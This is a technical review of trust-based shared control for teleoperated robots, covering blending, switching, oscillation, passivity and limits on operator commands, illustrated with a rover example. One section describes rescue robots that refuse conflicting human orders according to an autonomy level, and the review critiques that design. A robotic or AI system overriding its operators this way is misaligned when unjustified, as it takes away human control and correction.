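In *A Mixed-Initiative Haptic Teleoperation Strategy for Mobile Robotic Systems*, Saeidi, Wagner and Wang (2017) use two trust scores to control a robot that an operator drives with a haptic joystick, whose motors can push against the operator's hand. Human-to-robot trust sets the mix of human and robot commands. Robot-to-human trust, the robot's computed score of how good the operator's commands are, sets how hard the joystick pushes.

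The operator's command reaches the robot over a link with a varying delay. On the robot, an autonomous controller computes a velocity command of its own. The robot scales the two commands by a function of human-to-robot trust and adds them up, and a lower-level controller makes the wheels follow the total. The robot also computes a feedback force, scales it by a function of robot-to-human trust and sends it back to the joystick. (Delays and changing scales can make this loop unstable, so the design limits the energy that each part can put out.)

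The trust model is a time series, like Lee and Moray's. A simplified version with invented weights shows how the two scores might work together:

T(k) = 0.9 · T(k − 1) + 0.1 · P(k)

Here P is performance from 0 to 1, using the robot's performance for one trust score and the operator's for the other. Suppose both scores start at 0.8, then rain cuts the rover's performance to 0.2 while the operator performs at 0.9. After ten updates, trust in the rover has fallen to 0.41 and trust in the operator has risen to 0.87. If α equals trust in the rover, the software's share of the steering drops from 80% to 41%. If the force is proportional to one minus trust in the operator, it weakens by about a third, which reduces the strain on the operator's arm.

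Wang wants trust measures to be objective, but even a score based on performance can be wrong if the software misreads a puddle. If the software mistakes the puddle's rim for the edge of the track and scores the operator against it, an operator who correctly steers away from the ditch gets a low score. The joystick then pushes harder against the correction. The software also gives itself a high score, because it follows the mistaken edge perfectly, so it keeps its share of the steering.

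The Clemson tests that favoured trust-based aids over manual allocation included this kind of blending, but the benefit could have come from automatic help of any kind. The researchers would have to compare the scheme with a constant-weight blend to isolate the effect of trust.

*Trust-Based Control, Decision-Making, and Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration Systems* (Wang, 2018) describes an extension to several robots, in which the operator steers one leader and the others coordinate their motion with it. The system makes the most trusted robot the leader to improve performance. The operator feels the leader's position relative to its neighbours through the joystick, and robot-to-human trust again scales the force to reduce workload. In a convoy of three rovers, for example, the operator would feel a pull when the leader got too far ahead. If the leader's camera then got dirty and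 its trust score fell, the joystick would start steering a different rover.

### Two-way trust and an optimiser

*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) also uses trust in both directions, for remotely driven mobile robots whose operators and software may have different goals. Its method, bidirectional trust-based variable autonomy, estimates both kinds of trust with a Kalman filter and passes them to an optimiser that adjusts the degree of automation in real time.

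A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a noisy measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a trust of 0.70 with a variance of 0.01, while the latest joystick movements give a measurement of 0.50 with a variance of 0.03. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25, so the new estimate is 0.70 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65. One abrupt movement therefore changes the rover's steering only slightly. The filter takes less computation than OPTIMo's 300 bins, but it keeps only a mean and a variance, so it can't represent a distribution with two separate peaks.

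The optimiser works over a receding horizon, replanning as it goes like Saeidi and Wang's predictive controller, and chooses the commands with the lowest total cost. Trust can change how much each part of the cost counts. In a simplified version that plans only one step, the cost of a steering angle u might be:

cost(u) = (1 − α) · (u − u_human)² + α · (u − u_robot)²

The angle with the lowest cost is the weighted sum, so an optimiser with this cost and no other conditions reproduces ordinary blending. The advantage of an optimiser is that the designer can add conditions, such as a penalty for jerky steering or a ban on angles that lead to a collision.

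At the barrel, suppose the operator steers 20 degrees left, the software steers 20 degrees right and α is 0.4. The weighted sum is 4 degrees left, which hits the barrel. If the designer bans all angles below 12 degrees, the optimiser compares 12 degrees left, with an objective value of 448, and 12 degrees right, with a value of 640. It picks the lower value and goes left, as the operator wanted. With α at 0.6 it would go right. A small change in trust around 0.5 can therefore change the steering by 24 degrees, which brings back some of the abruptness of switching.

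Twenty people used both the full method and binary switching in a semi-autonomous navigation task. Compared with switching, the full method reduced self-rated workload by 14.3% and improved usability by 9.9%. It also balanced quick reactions with smooth driving.

This is the most direct evidence here that gradual adjustment can be easier on an operator than switching. It is weaker evidence that using trust helps, because the method also differed from switching in its optimiser. The same optimiser with constant weights might have scored just as well.

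### Why low trust need not mean low autonomy

When α follows trust, the software loses influence whenever the operator loses trust. Yingke Li and Fumin Zhang object to this rule in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*. Their robots follow either the human's plan or their own instead of blending steering commands, which avoids averaging the two into a path that hits the barrel. A robot's autonomy level is the probability that it refuses an instruction that conflicts with its own plan, so a robot at 0.9 obeys, on average, one conflicting instruction in ten.

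The scenario is a rescue after an earthquake. Robots can put out fires and carry the injured, but only the human can treat them. One building has a gas leak that will cause an explosion if nobody stops it, and only the robots can sense the gas. If the human orders a robot that is on its way to the leak to carry a victim, and the robot obeys, the explosion could kill everyone.

The human and the robots exchange only short messages, such as "Go to Building X" or a question about what a robot is doing. Li and Zhang infer trust from who sends which message to whom, and when. Their model gives each possible message a rate:

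rate = λ₀ · exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

The S terms are four influences on the rate, and each θ is the strength of one influence. The influences are how often the same message has gone between the same two team members, whether the receiver has been sending messages to the sender, whether the sender is the human, and how much the sender trusts the receiver. The software first fits the θ values to a person's practice games and trust ratings. During the mission, it holds these values fixed and uses Bayes' rule to find the level of trust that best explains the latest messages.

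For example, suppose an operator asks a robot for its status once a minute on average when trust is high and twice a minute when trust is low, and both levels are equally likely at first. If the operator then asks four times in one minute, the probability of low trust rises to 85%. If they don't ask at all, it falls to 27%, so silence counts as a sign of trust, just as an untouched joystick does.

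The result is a probability for each level of trust, and the designer can decide how cautiously to use it. If there is an 80% chance that trust is 0.9 and a 20% chance that it is 0.2, the average is 0.76. For safety-critical work, Li and Zhang suggest measures that emphasise the bad cases. A robot that considered only the worst fifth of the distribution would act as if trust were 0.2.

Li and Zhang accept that people tolerate more autonomy from robots they trust more. They object to robots that passively give up autonomy as trust falls, because a distrustful operator may stop using a robot or micromanage it. The operator then has more work, and the team loses abilities that only the robot has, such as sensing gas.

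They therefore use two strategies. While the relationship is stable, the robot matches its autonomy to the estimated trust. When work starts, or after something has damaged trust, it also tries to build or repair trust. A robot that overrides an order might explain why and ask for confirmation, or tell the operator how likely an explosion is. They also list apologies and denials as possible repairs.

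The argument depends on why trust is low. In the rescue, participants tended to begin with low trust because they didn't know the robots yet, and the robots had important information that the humans lacked, so more autonomy was likely to help. If a rover has lost its operator's trust by following puddles into a ditch, the distrust is justified, and matching control to trust rightly takes the steering away from faulty software. In that case, a reassuring message could help the rover keep control it shouldn't have.

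Sixteen students played the rescue as a computer game with two simulated robots. They succeeded significantly more often with the full strategy than with fixed autonomy levels (p < 0.001) and sent significantly fewer commands, which was the measure of workload (p < 0.05). Nearly all missions under the full strategy ended without an explosion. Successful missions took about as long under both conditions. All sixteen students preferred the full strategy, though two still wanted a way to override the robots.

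The experiment doesn't test the objection to matching, because no group played with robots that continuously matched trust without repairing it. Explanations may also have helped simply because a player who learns that a building is dangerous can send a robot there, whether or not they trust the robot more.

### Attention, trust and a safety constraint

Under the basic formula, lower trust gives the human more control. In *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration*, Yang, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose giving the robot more control instead, because they treat low attention and low trust as signs that the operator is in a poor state to drive.

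Equations predict both states over time. Attention fades, faster in complex tasks, and recovers with alerts and with trust. With the values from the simulation, trust changes at this rate per second:

dT/dt = −0.2 · (T − 0.3) + 0.3 · A · (1 − T) − 0.5 · F

The first term pulls trust toward a baseline of 0.3, the second raises it when attention A is high, and the third lowers it when there is a fault or disturbance F. If attention stays at 0.8 and nothing goes wrong, trust settles at about 0.68. A fault with F equal to 1 cuts it to about 0.28 within a second.

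The human's target share is the product of two S-shaped functions, one centred on an attention of 0.6 and the other on a trust of 0.5. The controller reduces this share further when the two states are far from their desired values, and keeps it between 15% and 85%. The actual share follows the target within about a second. The published settings give these targets:

| Operator's state | Attention | Trust | Human's share |
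|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.8 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Distracted | 0.5 | 0.68 | 23% |
| Attentive but sceptical | 0.9 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Just after a fault | 0.8 | 0.28 | 15% |

The rule sensibly gives a distracted operator less control, but it gives even less to a fully attentive operator who doubts the robot. A fault in the robot therefore gives the robot more control. In one simulation, a system fault at 15 seconds made trust collapse, and the human's share of control fell to its minimum. If the rover's edge detection failed, the rule would take the steering away from the operator just as they noticed the problem.

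The design prevents collisions with a separate safety constraint, called a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary based on the remaining distance. A rover might be allowed to approach the ditch at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, and at half that speed from 1 metre away. At every step, an optimiser finds the robot command closest to the planned one that satisfies the constraint even if the human pushes as hard as possible in the worst direction. The robot always needs some share of control to counter such a push, which is one reason for the 85% limit. The guarantee holds only if a suitable command exists and the optimiser doesn't have to relax the constraint.

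Yang and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated two-joint arm that was supposed to follow a circle past an obstacle. Random forces stood in for the human. The arm never violated the safety constraint, whatever maximum human force the controller assumed:

| Assumed maximum human force (N·m) | Tracking error | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.39 | 0 |
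| 1.5 | 2.43 | 0 |

However, the arm tracked its path poorly, with an error of 2.39, or about 137 degrees if the errors are in radians. It traced something like a semicircle and never fully returned to its path after the obstacle. It tracked worse than it did under a controller without the safety constraint, which violated the boundary, and worse than under one that combined the constraint with a fixed weight.

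The fixed-weight controller was safe too, so the safety came from the constraint, not the changing weight. It also had a better combined score for tracking, safety and effort. The adaptive controller scored higher only when Yang and colleagues added a score for adaptation. A fixed weight could hardly do well on that score, which is higher the more the weight changes and the closer it stays to the weight that attention and trust prescribe. Because the simulated human pushed at random, the test can't show what a real operator would gain or lose from having a smaller share of control.

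### When to blend and when to switch

Blending suits tasks in which the operator and the software have the same goal and their commands differ in degree, such as keeping to the middle of a track. The operator can nudge the rover without taking over completely, and the rover is never without a driver. Errors in the trust estimate also have less effect than they would if control switched at a trust threshold. If the two commands are 10 degrees apart and the estimate is off by 0.1, blending puts the steering off by 1 degree, whereas the same error near a switching threshold puts the wrong driver in control.

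When the options are distinct, the rover should pick one rather than blend them. This applies to the barrel and can apply to braking. If a forklift is crossing the track and the operator brakes while the software commands 1 metre per second, an equal blend of the two would drive the rover into the forklift at half that speed. The rover should follow the more cautious command.

A changing weight can also make it unclear who is in control. Suppose the operator wants to turn 20 degrees left, while the software steers 5 degrees right to avoid a puddle. With α at 0.5, the operator has to push the joystick to 45 degrees to get the turn they want, and they soon get used to doing so. The software interprets all this steering as a loss of trust and cuts α to 0.2. The rover now turns 35 degrees left even though the operator's hand hasn't moved, which looks from the control room like another fault in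 the rover.

The nominal share may not show who is in control either. In Yang and colleagues' design, the robot divides its planned command by its own share before the blend multiplies it by that share. Even when the human nominally has 85% of the control, the robot's planned command therefore reaches the joints at full strength, and the weight scales down only the human's push.

Blending also removes some of the evidence about trust. When an operator reaches for the joystick after leaving it alone, that gives OPTIMo a lot of information about trust, but in a blended system the operator may be holding the joystick all the time. The rover could estimate trust from the difference between the two commands instead, although a large difference may only mean that the operator is compensating for the software, as in the 45-degree turn.

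A display that shows both commands and the current weight would help the operator see why the rover turned. A button that sets α to 0 would let them take over completely when the display isn't enough. The rover could also blend the commands when both would steer it past an obstacle on the same side, and stop to let the operator choose when they wouldn't.

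## Keeping trust and autonomy from oscillating

A rover that adjusts its share of control to its operator's trust also changes that trust, because a larger share gives the operator more of the rover's driving to judge. Trust and autonomy therefore form a feedback loop. Over an hour, a rule that makes sense for a single decision can lead to the steering passing back and forth or never returning to the rover.

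### How autonomy affects trust

In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) measured one half of this loop by setting the robot's share of control themselves and asking people how much they trusted it. Twenty-four people tracked a path with a robot arm while tapping a rhythm on a keyboard. Their analysis compared a low robot share (20% of the weight in the blended command) with a high one (80%).

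At the high setting, participants rated the robot as more reliable and capable (p < 0.001), although they had less control over it. The average tracking error fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres. Participants also reported a lower workload, though neither their tapping nor their pupils showed a clear change.

Because the robot never erred, giving it more weight was bound to improve the tracking. Pan and colleagues accept that the higher ratings may reflect this improvement rather than the autonomy itself. Trust did correlate with tracking error (r = −0.56), but the calculation pooled data from the two settings, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

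Either way, the result suggests that when a robot is better at the task than its operator, giving it a larger share of control improves the work, which raises trust and leads to a still larger share. This positive feedback also works in reverse, so a small loss of trust can grow into a large one.

When a robot performs worse than its operator, allocating control by trust creates negative feedback. Giving the robot a larger share of control worsens the work and lowers trust, so the robot's share shrinks, the work improves and trust recovers. Negative feedback can keep a system steady, but a delay in the loop can make the system overshoot and oscillate.

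### Rapid switching and slow cycling

The trust equation that Xu fitted to one drone operator shows how such a loop might behave over time. On average, trust changes in each three-second window by:

−0.0089 + 0.0153 · p

Here p is the average performance, from 0 to 1. (The equation's other term, for changes in performance, cancels out in the long run.) The result is zero when p is 0.0089 / 0.0153, or about 58%. If performance stays above that on average, this person's trust climbs to its ceiling of 1, and if it stays below, trust sinks to 0.

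The calculations below are only illustrative. They apply this person's values to the rover, use only average changes, and leave out the corrections OPTIMo makes when the operator takes over or presses a button. They also depend on what the software records as performance while the operator is driving.

Suppose the rover drives when estimated trust is above 0.60 and the operator drives when it is below. Trust is at 0.609, and glare makes the software lose the track in every other window, whoever is driving. Each new failure lowers trust by 0.0118, and each recovery raises it by 0.0093. The estimate then moves to 0.597, 0.607, 0.595, 0.604, 0.592, 0.602 and 0.590, so control switches between the rover and the operator seven times in 21 seconds.

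Hysteresis stops this rapid switching. If the rover takes the steering back only when trust exceeds 0.65, it hands control to the operator once and stays in manual mode while the glare lasts.

A slower cycle is still possible. Suppose the rover can't follow the track in the rain at all, so p is 0 whenever it drives. The operator drives well, and the software counts this as good performance, so p is 1 in manual mode. Trust then rises from 0.60 to 0.65 in about 24 seconds, at 0.0064 per window, and falls back in about 18 seconds, at 0.0089 per window. Every 42 seconds or so, the rover takes over the steering, drifts toward the ditch and gives the steering back. A real operator would probably take the joystick well before the 18 seconds were up.

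Widening the band doesn't end this cycle. With thresholds at 0.60 and 0.80, trust takes about 94 seconds to rise and 67 to fall. The operator still drives about 58% of the time, because trust can return to the same level in each cycle only if performance averages 58%.

The long-run average also shows whether such a rule is worth having. In the invented figures for the alarm episode, steering took 30 points of effort and watching a distrusted rover took 20. An operator who steers 58% of the time and watches otherwise spends about 26 points on average. That is only 4 points less than steering all the time, before counting the effort of changing drivers. Saeidi and Wang's steady-state analysis makes this kind of prediction for their scheme, so a designer can reject a pair of thresholds before anyone drives with them.

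### Lock-out in manual mode

The slow cycle came from crediting the rover with the operator's good driving. If the software instead records no performance in manual mode and pauses the trust update, the estimate stays just below 0.60 and never reaches 0.65. The result is lock-out, in which the rover stays in manual mode even after the track has dried because it can't generate the performance data needed to restore its autonomy.

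Recording missing evidence as failure makes lock-out worse. With p at 0, the estimate falls from 0.59 to 0 in a little over three minutes. Even if the software then records perfect performance, the estimate takes about five minutes to climb back to 0.65. The operator can see that the rain has stopped and may trust the rover again long before then.

For an operator with these values, the outcome depends on which side of 58% the recorded performance falls in each mode:

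| Performance in manual mode | Performance in autonomous mode | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 58% | Above 58% | The rover ends up driving |
| Above 58% | Below 58% | The two take turns |
| Below 58% | Above 58% | The current driver keeps control |
| Below 58% | Below 58% | The operator ends up driving |

The third row is the most worrying. The rover may be the better driver, but if it starts in manual mode, it stays there.

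Keeping the steering software running in the background helps here, as it does when comparing trust and self-confidence. Xu's drone software logged on every camera frame whether it had lost the boundary and whether the participant was steering, so the log could provide evidence of the software's performance during takeovers. But finding the edge of the track is easier than following it, and an operator who keeps the rover in the middle of the track also gives the camera a clear view. The software may therefore seem more reliable in the background than it would be when steering. If so, the rover would take over too early, and the slow cycle would start again.

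Manual mode can also keep the trust estimate low, because the operator has to use the joystick and OPTIMo counts joystick use as a sign of low or falling trust. The designer should therefore either label this steering in the model as having an outside cause or leave joystick use out of the estimate until the operator is free to let go.

Blending stops the oscillation, but the result may be no better. Suppose the rover's authority weight equals the operator's trust, the operator drives perfectly and the rover fails completely, so that performance falls in proportion to the rover's share. Trust then settles at about 0.42, which leaves the failed rover with 42% of the steering. Because the trust estimate stays constant, it doesn't reveal the problem.

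If the rover drives perfectly and the operator can't drive at all, blending produces the positive feedback that Pan and colleagues' result suggests. Trust has an unstable balance point at 0.58. If it starts at 0.60, it grows until the rover has full control, but if it starts at 0.50, it falls to 0 in about six and a half minutes and the rover loses all control despite being the better driver. A new operator's initial doubts could therefore determine who ends up in control.

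### What the remedies cost in delay

Every remedy for switching too often also delays the switches that the rover should make. After a false alarm, for instance, the rover needs 24 seconds of perfect evidence to cross the narrow band and 94 seconds to cross the wide one.

A dwell time sets a minimum duration for each mode. Williams and colleagues used one in their swarm experiment, where the supervisor had to wait briefly between changes to the swarm's formation. The wait was meant to rule out Zeno behaviour, in which a system could in theory switch infinitely often in a finite time.

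Control theorists have worked out how long the wait must be. The physical reason for it is that each switch disturbs the system, and the disturbance needs time to fade before the next one. If a switch can multiply the disturbance by a factor ν, and the disturbance then fades at a rate γ, the average time between switches must satisfy:

average dwell time > ln(ν) / γ

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies this condition to systems that switch between control architectures while running. In its example, the minimum time between switches was 1.30 seconds. Frequent switching made the system unstable even though each architecture was stable by itself. Delay slows the fading, which raises the minimum.

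Suppose a change of driver can double the rover's distance from the middle of the track, and either driver then reduces that distance exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per second. Undoing the doubling takes ln(2) / 0.1, or about 7 seconds, so switches must be at least that far apart. If a lagging video link halves the rate, they must be at least 14 seconds apart. With more frequent switches, the rover can leave the track even if both drivers are competent.

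This condition concerns the rover's motion, which changes far faster than trust. A dwell time of 14 seconds would not interrupt the 42-second cycle. A dwell time of a minute would lengthen the cycle, but the failing rover would then keep steering itself for the full minute, during which trust would fall by about 0.18 and the rover could travel 60 metres. The dwell time should therefore apply only to the software's routine switches, not to operator takeovers or emergency braking.

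A designer can also filter the trust estimate before comparing it with the thresholds. If each new estimate gets a weight of 0.2 and the previous filtered value gets 0.8, the small swings in the glare example shrink to about a ninth of their size. But when trust falls steadily, the filtered value lags by up to four windows, or 12 seconds. The filter also delays the return of control, so a slow cycle continues and each repetition takes longer.

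Of these remedies, only a trial period of autonomy produces new evidence. The rover could ask for 30 seconds of control on a straight, dry stretch while the operator keeps a hand on the joystick. Ten perfect windows would raise this operator's trust by about 0.067, enough to lift an estimate of 0.59 above 0.65. That increase would not be enough if the estimate had fallen to 0 in the meantime, so it makes sense to pause the trust update between trials.

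The operator has to watch each trial closely, and a failed trial lowers trust further. With a trial every five minutes, the rover may also wait that long after the track has dried before trying again. Doubling the interval after each failure would annoy the operator less in steady rain but add to the delay when the weather improves. Passing a trial on a straight track is also little evidence of how the rover will handle harder ground, so it should not be enough for the rover to regain control of the steering for the bend beside the ditch.

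### Inertia in the operator

The operator adds a delay that designers cannot remove. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) modelled people who repeatedly decide whether to rely on a machine. They extended decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to act on. In their model, each decision starts from the preference left over from the last one, so reliance has inertia.

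A simplified form of the idea is:

preference(n) = (1 − s) · preference(n − 1) + s · (T − S)

T is trust, S is self-confidence and s sets how quickly the preference responds to T − S. Suppose s is 0.1, and the operator lets the rover drive when the preference is above 0.1 and takes over when it is below −0.1. Between those values, whoever is driving continues to drive. If the preference starts at 0.3 and the rover's failures lower T − S from 0.3 to −0.3, the operator takes over only at the eleventh step. If T − S recovers after five steps, the operator never takes over, so their behaviour doesn't show that T − S fell.

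So the operator has hysteresis too. When both the rover and its operator wait for strong evidence, their delays add up, and a rule that seems quick in isolation can respond late. Gao and Lee's model also links reliance to information. An operator who isn't using the automation may learn nothing about how it would perform, so their real trust can get stuck along with the rover's estimate of it. Displaying the background software's steering commands would help update both.

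The 21 participants in Xu's drone study flew the same routes twice. Their trust ratings clearly differed between the two rounds, but their rate of takeovers did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). A designer who judged the loop by takeovers alone might conclude that it had settled while trust was still changing. Several participants also said their trust fluctuated a lot at first, which is a reason to use wider bands in an operator's first sessions.

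The models that Williams and colleagues fitted to data from their swarm supervisors give some reason to doubt that trust always ends up at its minimum or maximum. Their equation multiplies the previous trust value by a factor at each step. If the factor is below 1, older experiences have less effect over time and trust can settle at a level in between, which Xu's equation doesn't allow.

The factors were close to 1, so the fading was usually slow. For the optimistic group, the factor during good performance was 0.971, which halves the distance to the settling level in about 24 steps. For the pessimistic group it was 0.997, and halving the distance takes about 230 steps. If both groups supervised rovers with the same dwell time, the rover might switch before a pessimist's trust had time to respond to the last change. These models were fitted to people's responses to a swarm that did not adapt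 to their trust.

### When the operator and the software fight for control

The best experimental evidence on repeated switching comes from a system that doesn't use trust at all. The switching software that Chiou and colleagues built compares the robot's speed toward its goal with the speed that an expert planner would choose on a map without unexpected obstacles. It smooths the difference with a moving average:

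average(n) = 0.06 · error(n) + 0.94 · average(n − 1)

When the average error reaches about 0.07 metres per second, the software switches modes, whichever one is active. An idle robot produces the largest possible error, 0.1 metres per second, and the average then takes 20 updates to reach the threshold. The software makes an exception when the robot is reversing, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot. Chiou and colleagues chose the two values so that the software would switch roughly when people had switched in an earlier experiment.

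They tested it first with 16 people and a simulated robot, then with 12 people and a real robot in a university building. Sensor noise or an unexpected obstacle hampered the autonomous driving, and a second task distracted the operators. Workload is on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Robot | Who could switch modes | Time | Workload | Switches | Started by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | – |
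| Simulated | Software | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulated | Both | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Real | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | – | – |
| Real | Operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 | – |
| Real | Both | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, teams were fastest when both the operator and the robot could switch control. Operators also finished each round of the second task, comparing rotated shapes, in 34.5 seconds instead of 40, about as quickly as when they did that task alone. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the same people had done the operator-only version seven months earlier.

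The advantage disappeared with the real robot. Completion times did not differ significantly between operator-only and shared switching, but shared switching raised the number of switches from 9.1 to 15.1. The software started only 3.4 of those, so the operators switched 11.7 times, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. This increase is consistent with operators often undoing the software's choices.

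Control switched back and forth when the operator's goal differed from the software's. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to squeeze past a box in a doorway. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back to finish what they were doing. Many participants said they generally trusted the software, but they also felt it restricted their driving and was sometimes intrusive.

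The more often the software switched, the longer people took (r = 0.68). Chiou and colleagues point out that conflicts over control may have slowed people down, or that the software may have stepped in more often for people who were already slow.

A dwell time did not prevent the conflict. After each switch, the software restarted its moving average and could not switch again for a couple of seconds, which is less time than it takes to read a sign. A much longer wait would have left an overloaded operator without help. Chiou and colleagues propose predicting what the operator intends, explaining each switch, and letting the operator and the software negotiate before a change. A simpler rule might also help. If the operator reverses a switch within ten seconds, the software could stop switching until the operator hands back control or the robot has stood idle for a while.

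Basing switches on trust instead of performance would not remove the cause of the conflict. An operator who reverses an unwanted switch has taken over from the robot, and OPTIMo would treat that as evidence of lost trust. If a rover used a trust threshold, the conflict might therefore end quickly with the rover locked in manual mode.

### What passivity guarantees

A haptic joystick can also oscillate for a physical reason. A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received plus any energy stored at the start. A spring is passive because it returns at most the work put into compressing it. A motor can give out more than this because it draws on an outside power supply.

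When the robot's trust in the operator scales the feedback force, a change in trust can make the joystick return more energy than the operator put in. Suppose the rover's feedback force is 4 newtons. The joystick applies half of it while the operator pushes the handle 10 centimetres, so the operator puts in 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 joules. Then the robot's trust drops, and the joystick applies the full force as the handle moves back the same distance, returning 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 joules. If this happened on every swing, the handle would shake harder and harder. A delay on the link can cause the same problem, because the force arrives after the movement it was meant to resist.

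In the haptic scheme by Saeidi, Wagner and Wang, both the scales and the delay vary. Wang's slides describe how the Clemson group kept it passive. Connecting passive parts produces a larger passive system, so the group could treat the joystick, the link and the robot separately:

- A local controller makes the joystick passive with respect to a signal that combines its position and speed. Position matters because the operator holds the stick in a certain position to command a certain speed.
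- The link sends force and velocity in combined form, as waves. This wave transformation, with suitable scaling and filtering, keeps the link from adding energy despite varying delays and trust scales.
- On the robot, a passivity observer keeps a running account of the energy going in and out. When the account goes into deficit, a passivity controller adds damping to absorb the excess.

In the joystick example, the account would have a deficit of 0.2 joules, which extra damping would have to absorb. The damping reduces responsiveness somewhat because it also resists wanted movements. The group also extended the analysis to its version with several robots and a changing leader.

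Passivity keeps the physical loop stable, but it doesn't ensure that trust settles. The energy analysis tracks forces and velocities, and trust enters only as a scale factor that may vary. The rover's share of the steering could swing between 30% and 70% every 42 seconds while the joystick remained passive. The operator would feel a smooth handle but not know whether they or the rover was driving. A designer therefore needs to analyse trust separately, even after proving that the scheme is passive.

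### Limits that the robot's help can't move

Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, address a related problem in which faulty help from the automation shifts the limits meant to contain it. Their system limits a pilot's workload, which it calculates from the size of the pilot's commands and how quickly they change. An earlier version of the method calculated the acceptable workload from the actual flight, which the automation was helping to control. When that help slowly went wrong, it changed the flight and therefore the limits, so the system kept admitting the faulty commands.

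The new version simulates the pilot flying the same task without help. It uses this simulation, which the automation can't influence, to set the workload limits, and it also limits how far the real flight may depart from the simulated one. At every step, an optimiser chooses the help closest to what the automation proposes within these limits. Giving no help always satisfies the limits, so a solution always exists.

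Uzun and Yildiz tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The figures show the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone:

| Automation's help | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
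| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits contained all four faults, but they also removed more than half of the benefit when the help worked. The mathematical guarantee covers the workload limits and the distance from the simulated flight, but it assumes that the pilot behaves like the model. No people took part in the tests, and a real pilot would not match the model exactly as the simulated one did.

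A trust rule has the same weakness, since the rover's driving changes the trust that determines how much it may drive. Misplaced trust could grow during a long dry spell and leave the rover with full control when the rain starts. The remedy doesn't transfer directly, because it simulates the workload of a pilot flying alone, and an operator without a rover has no trust in one to simulate. The designer would need another reference that the rover's current driving can't affect, such as its measured error on a surveyed stretch of track, and could use it to cap the rover's share of control no matter how high trust rises.

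## Letting the robot judge the operator and limit commands

Operators make mistakes too, and a robot can restrict their commands as well as its own. Xu's robots obey every joystick command. A robot that scores the operator's driving could instead give skilled drivers full control and limit the commands of poor ones. The Clemson joystick used such a score only to set how hard it pushed back, while other designs use it to change the commands that reach the wheels.

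### Five ways to limit a command

Suppose the rover is three metres from the ditch, and an operator watching a delayed video steers toward it. The rover could respond in several ways:

| Method | What the rover does | What the operator can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Smooths out quick changes in the command | Any turn they hold for long enough |
| Scaling | Turns by half the requested angle | Up to half of the sharpest turn |
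| Delaying | Waits two seconds, or until the operator confirms | The full turn, but late |
| Refusing | Ignores the command and stops | Nothing, until they ask for something else |
| Replacing | Steers away from the ditch | Only what the rover has chosen |

Filtering commands helps if the operator has a shaky hand, but it only briefly delays a steady command to steer into a ditch. Scaling commands down makes oversteering less harmful but also weakens an emergency turn. Delaying commands gives the operator time to notice that the video is lagging, so it suits risky manoeuvres but should never apply to the brake.

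Refusing or replacing a command demands more of the rover's software. The software has to detect that the command is bad, then either fall back on a safe action, such as stopping, or find a better command.

### Scoring a crane operator

In *Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control*, Broad, Schultz and colleagues (2016) combined filtering and scaling on a simulated crane. The crane's winch runs along an overhead rail, and a load hangs from it on a string. If a person drives the winch directly, the load swings like a pendulum. With shared control, the person uses a gamepad to trace where the load should go, and the software moves the winch and the string to make the load follow. The software plans over a one-second window, so the load responds about a second late.

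After each trial, the software uses the Fréchet distance to measure how far the load strayed from the requested path. If a person walked the requested path and a dog walked the load's actual path, with neither allowed to turn back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest leash that let both reach the end. If the load stays within 20 centimetres of the requested path except at one corner, where it swings out by 60, the distance is about 60 centimetres, so one bad swing can determine the score.

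A large deviation usually means that the person asked for movements too abrupt for the crane. The score therefore measures how easy the commands are to follow, not how sensible they are. A rover operator would score well for steering smoothly into the ditch and badly for swerving around a forklift. Wheels slipping on wet gravel would also lower the score, though the operator would not be at fault.

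The software then updates its trust in the operator, which always stays between 0.1 and 1:

new trust = old trust + γ · P(deviation)

Here P is the probability of the latest deviation according to a bell curve fitted to the person's own past deviations, and γ is a learning rate. Broad and colleagues write that trust should fall as the deviation grows, but the printed formula can't do this. A probability is never negative, so the formula can only move trust in one direction, set by the sign of γ. The bell curve also peaks at the person's average deviation, so an unusually bad trial would change trust less than an ordinary one.

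In the experiment, trust ended higher than it began for seven people and lower for three, which the formula can't produce with a γ of fixed sign. Anyone who wants to reuse the method therefore has to repair the update. One simple repair, which is not in the paper, is to compare each deviation with the person's average:

new trust = old trust + γ · (average − deviation) / spread

With γ at 0.05, an average of 40 centimetres and a spread of 10, a deviation of 60 centimetres lowers trust by 0.10 and one of 30 centimetres raises it by 0.05. The rule still rewards improvement more than skill, because someone who is always 40 centimetres off keeps the same trust as someone who is always 10 centimetres off. Using the same fixed standard for everyone would avoid this.

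Trust sets two limits on the operator's input. One is the cutoff of a low-pass filter, which lets slow movements through and removes quick ones. The other is the speed:

cutoff = 2.9 · trust³ + 0.1 hertz

speed = trust · requested speed

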